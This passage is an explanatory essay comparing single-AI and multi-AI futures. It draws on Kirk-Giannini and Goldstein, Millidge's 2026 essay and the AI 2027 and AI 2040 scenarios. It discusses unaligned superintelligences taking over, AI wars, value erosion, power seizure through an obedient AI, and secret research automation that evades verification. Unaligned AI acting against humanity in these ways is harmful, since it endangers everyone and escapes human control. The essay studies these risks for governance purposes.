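Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that several superintelligences would be safer for humanity than one. If each new AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, meaning that its goals fit human interests, then humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good outcome when a single AI wins. If there are many AIs instead, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people might survive as part of a coalition.

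This argument works only if the AIs' goals are at least partly independent. If ten AIs each have an independent 10 percent chance of being aligned, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one is. If all ten developers use the same flawed training method, that chance could be close to 10 percent. An aligned minority might also be too weak to help. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, neither of the two superhuman AIs is aligned, so having two does not save anyone. The follow-up turns out better because one of its three AIs is aligned and runs on most of America's computing power.

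Competition between AIs is also dangerous. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that long wars between AIs could kill people even if neither side targeted them. Rivals may also release unsafe systems or attack first. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, adds that competition could slowly erode the AIs' values, presumably because those that give up the most to win tend to outcompete the others. More projects make a single winner less likely, but they also make it harder for people to agree not to build dangerous AI, or to find it and shut it down.

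A company with a clear lead could be more careful. OpenBrain hesitates to pause because DeepCent is only two months behind, whereas a company two years ahead could spend a year checking its AI and still be first. But it might choose not to, and nobody else could force it to. If its AI were unsafe, there might be no other AI strong enough to resist it. If its AI were perfectly obedient, *AI 2027* warns that whoever controlled it could take total power and keep it without support from the public or even former allies. In the hopeful ending, the committee uses that power mostly well, but only because *AI 2027* was written that way.

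*AI 2040: Plan A* proposes keeping several projects at a similar level and slowing them all down, to avoid both sets of dangers. Verification is essential to this plan because if one participant secretly automated its research while the others kept to the agreed pace, and r was well above 1, it would have a fast takeoff and no close competitors.
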